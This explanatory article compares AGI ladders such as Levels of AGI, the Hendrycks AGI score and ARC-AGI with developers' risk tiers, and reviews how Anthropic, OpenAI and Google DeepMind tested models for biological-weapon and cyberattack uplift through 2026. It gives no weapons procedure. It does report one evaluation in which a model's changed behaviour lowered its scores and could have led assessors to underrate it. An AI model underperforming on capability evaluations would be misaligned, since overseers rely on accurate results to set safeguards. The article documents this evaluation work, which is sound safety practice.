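# How AI models reach high risk tiers while ranking low on scales of general intelligence

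## What do general ladders and risk tiers each measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers have drawn up several general ladders, which are scales that rank AI systems by how well they perform across a wide range of tasks, with AGI at or near the top.

Companies that build advanced AI models also sort them into risk tiers, which are set out in their safety policies. Models in these tiers need stronger safeguards because they might help someone cause severe harm. The harm that has mattered most so far is an attack with a biological weapon.

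In 2025, several models entered a high risk tier, mainly because of concerns about biological weapons, while general ladders still placed them well short of AGI. (People dispute whether the models of late 2026 are still well short of AGI.) What each scale measures explains much of the difference between the two ratings.

### Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind set out one of the best-known general ladders, "Levels of AGI", in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024). They posted the paper in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

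Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions of AGI, which do not agree. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many different things. Morris and colleagues accept that breadth matters, but reply that a system that writes code or does mathematics but isn't reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. Their ladder therefore rates systems on both performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

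The performance levels are:

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human

There is also a Level 0 for tools that contain no AI, such as a calculator.

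A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as about 90 in every 100 people in the comparison group. Levels 2 and above are harder to reach than they look because the group consists only of adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent adults.

Generality has only two columns, narrow and general. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Robotic skills would add to generality, but a system can reach AGI without them.

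Every level has a narrow and a general version, and the general version is much harder to reach. A general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so better results on a few do not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues applied this rule to ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023. The models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so their overall rating was Level 1, "Emerging AGI". No public system had yet reached Competent AGI, the level that best matches many older ideas of what AGI would be.

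AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the reverse case. It outperforms the world's top scientists at this task, which puts it at Level 5, the highest performance level. But predicting protein shapes is its only task, so it belongs in the narrow column as a "Superhuman Narrow AI" and is no closer to AGI than a chess program is.

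Morris and colleagues left the ladder unfinished. They did not propose a test or specify which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be "a very high percentage", probably below 100%. They describe their own placements as approximate. Anyone who places a model on the ladder has to make these choices, so two careful people could reasonably put the same model on different rungs.

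A rating does not oblige anyone to act when a system reaches a given level. The group would like developers to publish the mix of levels a model shows across different tasks, and it discusses which risks may appear at each level.

### Risk tiers

A risk tier starts from a particular harm and combines a threat model, a capability threshold and a set of safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how these fit together.

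A threat model describes how the harm could happen: who would attempt it, how they would do it, which obstacle the AI model would remove and what damage would follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one for known chemical and biological weapons, in which individuals or groups with fairly modest resources attempt mass murder. The worry is that a sufficiently capable model "could raise novices to the level of experts". In these policies, a novice is someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and no weapons expertise.

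Within this threat model, Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It reasons that an attacker with chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give others a chance to notice in time.

A capability threshold is a description, written in advance by the developer, of an ability that would put a model in a higher tier. The model moves up if it has that ability or if the developer has not ruled that out. Each hazard has its own thresholds, and nobody averages the results across hazards. In 2025, Anthropic had thresholds for weapons and separate ones for the automation of AI research, so a model could cross one and stay below the other.

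The safeguards are what the developer must have in place for a model at the threshold. For help to novices with weapons, Anthropic's 2025 policy required AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which has a deployment part and a security part:

- The deployment measures have to withstand people who try persistently to misuse the model. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen a user's questions and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous material.
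- The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. They cover criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not a state that targets the company specifically.

The "level" in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) refers to a set of safeguards, not a grade of intelligence. Until October 2024, Anthropic also used the term for models. The company first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, calling this "a precautionary decision". A model can come under ASL-3 because its developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, whereas a system reaches a level on a general ladder only through performance it has shown.

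### The thresholds for known weapons

The threshold behind that first activation was called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's short definition was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The company was cautious because this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

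A longer definition in the same policy makes the comparison more exact. It compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The attacker has funding and up to a year, but starts with no specialised expertise. Anthropic admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It fixed the date to see how much risk the current generations of models create. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would be compared only with its predecessor, and a large total increase in risk could look like a series of small ones.

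OpenAI sets a similar bar in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High capability tier in biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what they could have had anyway, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. Before it releases a model in this tier, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

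The two definitions are similar, but Anthropic's also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and extended to deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's concerns creating one. Both describe much the same person and concern weapons that already exist, so a model can qualify without inventing anything.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and lists it alongside CB-2, a threshold for novel weapons. A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes about a new model.

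CB-1 describes the same kind of novice as the older CBRN-3 definition, with the same example of an undergraduate degree. It no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that the main obstacle to making those is getting the materials, whereas knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons. The weapon must now also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which CBRN-3 did not explicitly require.

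Anthropic's response to models at the threshold changed less. Under the new policy, it plans to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections for such models. It still calls those protections "ASL-3", though it no longer defines future requirements by numbered levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, has the same definition for known weapons. In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-1 more simply as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon.

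Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Readers comparing models need the date and the version to know what being over the threshold means for each model.

### How developers test for a tier

All of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model's own exam score is therefore at best indirect evidence of uplift.

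Anthropic has measured uplift in controlled trials that gave participants two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, scored 42% and the control group scored 25%. Uplift is the ratio of the two scores, here about 1.7.

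The ratio depends on how well the control group does. If that group had scored 35%, perhaps because it had better search tools, the same 42% would have given an uplift of only 1.2. A threshold's baseline year can affect the ratio in the same way.

A written plan does not prove that someone could build the weapon, and no responsible tester would run the experiment to find out. Developers instead rely on proxy tests, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Examples include the trial above, multiple-choice virology questions with images, and exercises in understanding laboratory protocols. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from strong results on such tasks how much Claude would help someone carry out a complex project over several months.

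Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions can appear not to know the answers. Anthropic therefore assumes that attackers might get around the refusals or steal the weights, and it tests versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied search and research tools in many of the tests. In the automated tests, its staff studied the model's failures, refined their prompts, and reported the highest score among the several versions they ran.

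A system's place on a general ladder can also depend on how well people prompt it. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was an Expert system in principle, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that bring out its best work. Weak elicitation may lower a system's rating by a level on a ladder, and in a risk assessment it may leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

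### The scales side by side

The table compares Levels of AGI with the tiers for known weapons.

| | General ladder | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | The system's own performance | The help a model could give someone to cause a particular harm |
| Compared with whom | Adults who have the skill | The same novice without the model, using tools from an earlier year |
| Over how many fields | Most cognitive tasks | One hazard at a time |
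| What follows from a rating | No set consequence | Stronger safeguards |

Morris and colleagues knew about risk tiers when they built the ladder, and they cite the first version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 while they were writing. They suggested that any future AGI benchmark should include items matched to the capabilities in that policy, which would connect points on the ladder to specific risks and precautions. They also expected that, below the level of Expert AGI, most risks would come from what people did with AI systems, including deliberate misuse, which is the kind of risk that CBRN-3 and High capability address.

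They saw that their suggested public test of dangerous skills would give malicious actors something to optimise for. On balance they still favoured including such tests, because most of the skills also have good uses. They wanted testers to run these tests in isolated settings.

A benchmark of that kind would include both sorts of evidence, but it would not merge the two ratings. Tasks on weapons-related biology would be a small part of a test that also covers language, mathematics, social understanding, creativity and much else. A model could do well on all the biology tasks and stay at the same level on the general ladder, because that level depends on most of the other tasks.

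## Which models entered a high risk tier, and on what evidence?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because it might help someone make a biological weapon. All three said that their tests had not settled whether the model was over the relevant threshold, and that they were being cautious. OpenAI later reasoned in the same way about a model that might help with cyberattacks.

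### Claude Opus 4

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided, before it had test results for its next, most advanced model, to give that model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic wanted the protections to be ready before a model needed them and expected to need practice in running them.

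Anthropic could therefore launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without tests proving that the model was dangerous. It could return the model to ASL-2 if further work showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's uplift trial on planning a biological weapon. Each group had 8–10 people. They could use any software they liked, and those with Claude also had its research tools. In the system card, Anthropic reports average scores of 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 25% for the control group.

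Anthropic put the uplift from Claude Opus 4 at 2.53. According to its threat analysis, uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

Such a narrow margin was unreliable because the groups were small, and Anthropic reported the averages for both the control group and the Opus 4 group as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given an uplift of nearly 2.9, above the threshold.

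No group could have reached the upper line, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic also expressed this line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the group with Claude would have needed 105%. With a control group scoring this high, the trial could help clear a model but could not have shown "significant additional risk" by Anthropic's own measure.

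Every participant's plan, with or without Claude's help, also contained what Anthropic calls critical failures, so even the better plans would probably not have worked as written. Anthropic added that a written exercise is a much weaker test than the real task. It leaves out access to materials, the attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down.

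Anthropic also relied on red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful help from a model. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days. In a written report, they assessed whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, with no set pass mark. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

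Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Anthropic cited this impression and better scores on some proxy tests as reasons for activating ASL-3.

Results on the automated tests were mixed. The clearest advance was on two long virology tasks, which required the model to get every step of a process right. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds for ruling a model out of ASL-3, a score above 80% as a sign that it belonged there, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

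Other tests moved less or no longer told Anthropic much:

- In a multiple-choice virology test with images, experts average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten them, so Anthropic considered the test too easy to separate its newer models.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17. The threshold was 27, and the two previous Claude models had each managed 18. Anthropic considered the grading unreliable because people had to mark the answers by hand.
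- On four parts of LAB-Bench, a public test of skills for biology research, Claude Opus 4 matched or beat people on three. It was well below them at interpreting figures, and the threshold required human-level results on all four.

Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, though some thought that people overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world, and its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

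Almost all of this evidence concerns biology, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

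### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, under the lighter safeguards. The two models took many of the same tests, so comparing their results shows why their safeguards differed. The virology scores in this table come from tests that allowed each model five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's reference points | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
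| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ASL-3 above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ASL-3 above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Both of Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic wanted further evidence before deciding. That evidence came mainly from the uplift trial and from Deloitte's experts, who found the model similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Claude Opus 4.

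The trial is not strong evidence by itself. Anthropic's reported ranges for the two models overlap slightly (50–76% for Opus 4 and 31–53% for Sonnet 4). The participants with Claude Sonnet 4 also used an earlier version, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The virology tasks and the experts' reports strengthen the case for treating the models differently.

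Outside biology the models were much closer, and Claude Opus 4 entered the higher tier only because of the risk from weapons. Anthropic gave both models 42 hard software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. On average, Claude Opus 4 solved 16.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, both short of Anthropic's 50% threshold for the test. Anthropic's researchers also agreed unanimously that Claude Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague unaided.

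### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a question across many websites, operate a web browser and run code. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines a model in that tier as one that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it said that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

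The scores were close to those of o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 that OpenAI had not put in the tier. OpenAI ran four main sets of questions:

- **Virology troubleshooting.** On 350 questions with images, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- **Faulty laboratory procedures.** The model had to explain in its own words how to fix 108 published procedures into which the testers had put errors. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models, but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
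- **Tacit knowledge.** These questions are meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Every model beat 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile. None beat 80%, the score that experts reached by consensus.
- **Long answers on biological threats.** ChatGPT agent and o3 with web access both scored above 20% in every category.

These results alone do not explain why OpenAI treated one model as High and not the other. OpenAI said that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the tier and that ChatGPT agent was a further small improvement. It believed that enough of these steps could move a model past the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself.

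This is a reasonable way to deal with gradual progress. If models improve in small steps, one of those steps has to cross the threshold, and it may look no bigger than the others. But this doesn't justify placing the threshold between o3 and ChatGPT agent, since OpenAI could have made much the same case for o3 three months earlier.

The best evidence of a real difference was in how well the model did research on the web. Eight staff from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks and accidents, tried the model without its safeguards. They found it better than o3 on tasks where gathering and comparing sources helped, and about as good on tasks where this helped little. Two virologists who spent about ten hours questioning it also noticed that it gave more accurate references than earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to find.

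SecureBio measured the difference with ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which gives any other model an advantage. On 15 hard questions from SecureBio's virology test, where searching helped less, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 had.

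While SecureBio was working through two of its other question sets, the product's behaviour appeared to change. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds, instead of searching and running code, and its scores on those questions fell below o3's. An assessor with only those results might have concluded that the new model was weaker.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to most help graduate students, and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. Both groups know more than the novice in OpenAI's definition.

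The experts were more doubtful about how much the model would help less experienced users. These users would still need practical skills, and the model gave some wrong details that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept going anyway.

OpenAI's decision depended on exam-style questions, expert opinion and the trend across its models. None of this measures how much better novices do with the model, which Anthropic's trial tried to measure. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

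### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets a lower alert threshold and regularly runs "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models. A model that reaches the alert threshold may be approaching the critical level.

Google DeepMind's first critical level for weapons is CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it can substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties, compared with what that person could do without generative AI.

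Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, appears to have been the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for help with weapons. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) names an earlier model that had reached the equivalent threshold for cybersecurity, but none that had reached the one for weapons.

The model scored higher than its predecessors on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google DeepMind reported. The company uses these tests mainly to identify models too weak to pose a severe risk, since the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. On open-ended questions, the model's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get a user through all the main obstacles.

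The judgement depended mainly on red-teaming by eight experts from inside the company and seven from outside. They estimated how much the model would raise a determined attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They differed on the chance of success without the model, but found that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

Independent testing groups reported that the model's answers varied and that some contained errors only an expert would notice. This weakness matters for this threshold because an attacker with few resources is unlikely to have that expertise.

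Google DeepMind concluded that it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It could not rule this out, so it launched the model with additional safeguards.

Google DeepMind reached a different verdict on the same model's cybersecurity risk. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was also at the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had been before it, but Google DeepMind decided that Deep Think had not reached the critical level because it still struggled with the challenges that most resembled real attacks. According to ConductAtlas' copy of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the later models Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold but not the critical level.

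Google DeepMind's two-stage system makes it easier to see how sure the company is, because its table of results has a separate entry for a model whose status is undecided. OpenAI labeled ChatGPT agent "High" despite having doubts, which readers have to find in the system card.

### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity and its first model of any kind in that tier, on 5 February 2026. A model belongs in the tier if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

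OpenAI again lacked "definitive evidence". It explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the model had passed all of its "canary thresholds", which are test scores that warn of a possible High capability. There were three tests:

- Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, which OpenAI used to see how consistently a model could find and exploit them
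- Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an operation from start to finish

This trigger was clearer than the one for ChatGPT agent because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough, but when OpenAI released it, the company said it expected models to cross the High threshold soon.

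The measured improvement over an older model could still be small. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, and the older model scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring that might catch a real attacker, and they contained less clutter than networks in real use. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex left some Cyber Range scenarios unsolved.

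An outside test by the security company Irregular gave similar grounds for doubt. Irregular reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model was strong on single, well-defined tasks, such as explaining a flaw, but weaker at long-range planning and adapting to new circumstances. The model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Irregular described the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture".

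Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The system card supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

### Ratings in late 2026

OpenAI's next cybersecurity tier is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

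In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, then stated that the model "meets our Critical threshold". A developer can therefore place a model in a risk tier because it has found the dangerous ability, and not only as a precaution.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that OpenAI rates both as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra is rated High in AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research.

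GPT-6.2 Astra has the same biology rating that ChatGPT agent had 16 months earlier. The High tier has no subdivisions, and a model stays there until it reaches Critical. SecureBio tested the new model before release and found it highly capable. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio described mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities".

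By contrast, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that the company's models had not yet reached a critical capability level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Almost a year earlier, Google DeepMind had left the question open for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

The table gives the latest ratings for OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's High tier in biology is its CB-1 threshold. Google's critical level is not equivalent to OpenAI's Critical tier, despite the similar name. For biology, Google's first critical level is closer to OpenAI's High.

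| Developer and model | As of | Biology | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical in cybersecurity, High in AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical in cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement |
| Google, Gemini models | July 2026 | Critical capability level not reached | Gemini 3.1 Pro at the alert threshold in cybersecurity, below the critical level |

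## Where did the same models stand on general ladders?

The first high-tier models fell well short of AGI on the general scales of 2025. GPT-5 is the clearest example. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and treated its reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry, the tier that ChatGPT agent had entered a month before. In October, a group of researchers scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% means AGI.

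### How GPT-5 scored 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people to measure how far a model is from that standard.

The abilities tested come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. Psychologists built it from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tasks on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, which includes several narrower ones.

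Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and divided those points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, a model can earn 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A model's AGI score is the sum of the points it earns.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
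| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday or what is on a shared grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every conversation. They think it may be the biggest obstacle to AGI.

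GPT-5 also scored zero on parts of some areas where its total was better. It earned no points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), for visual reasoning such as mentally rotating a shape, or for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

Users may not notice these weaknesses, because developers can work around them. A model can reread a very long conversation if it cannot store memories, or search the web if it recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a model look more general than it is.

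The score is inexact because people grade the tasks by judgement, so two graders could reach different totals. It also weights the ten abilities equally, which is only one option. But the choice of weights doesn't explain most of GPT-5's shortfall, since leaving out long-term memory storage would still give it only 57 of the remaining 90 points, or 63%. A high total could also mislead, because a model with 90% and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the full set of scores along with the total.

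Biology has very little effect on the total. Science is worth 2 points, shared among biology, physics and chemistry, and GPT-4 already had both points in 2023. GPT-5 could have known far more virology than GPT-4 without scoring higher on this part of the scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that a model could become dangerous before it became general. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. That requires much more capability than OpenAI's High tier, which covers models that could help a novice with a known threat.

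### New puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out something new from a few examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first one, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs them. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Specialist knowledge, including biology, helps little.

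In 2025, the foundation held a contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered and the best system scored 24%. The teams built their own systems, so this result doesn't show how well the large commercial models did.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, the highest of any commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by the start of December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). Anthropic had released it under ASL-3, like Claude Opus 4 six months earlier. Any earlier high-tier model on ARC Prize's list therefore scored no higher than 37.6%. ARC Prize wrote at the time that AGI still needed new ideas.

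### The rating on Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues revised *Levels of AGI* in September 2025, after Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 had come out. They did not rate any of the new models, and their text still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI and gives no reason to rate the models of 2025 any higher. Morris and colleagues published no benchmark that could settle whether the newer models deserve a higher rating.

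"Levels of AGI" explains that someone could show a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. It also treats the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality. GPT-5's zero for storing new memories is therefore a good reason not to call it Competent AGI, even though it wrote well and got full marks in mathematics. This is only an inference, because the ladder compares models with skilled adults, while the AGI score compares them with a well-educated adult.

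### Scores in 2026

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, predict how it will respond, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. The score also depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

In May, the best models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 held the record with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 models scored almost 100% in September, and the leading models from Google and Anthropic had caught up by November. The table gives figures from these reports and from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

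| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | Test not yet launched |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

The results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations.

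In July, OpenAI had reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense the conversation.

People can reasonably disagree about which score to use. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But human players remember what they were just thinking, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each turn may understate what the model can do in normal use.

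With the more generous harness, GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

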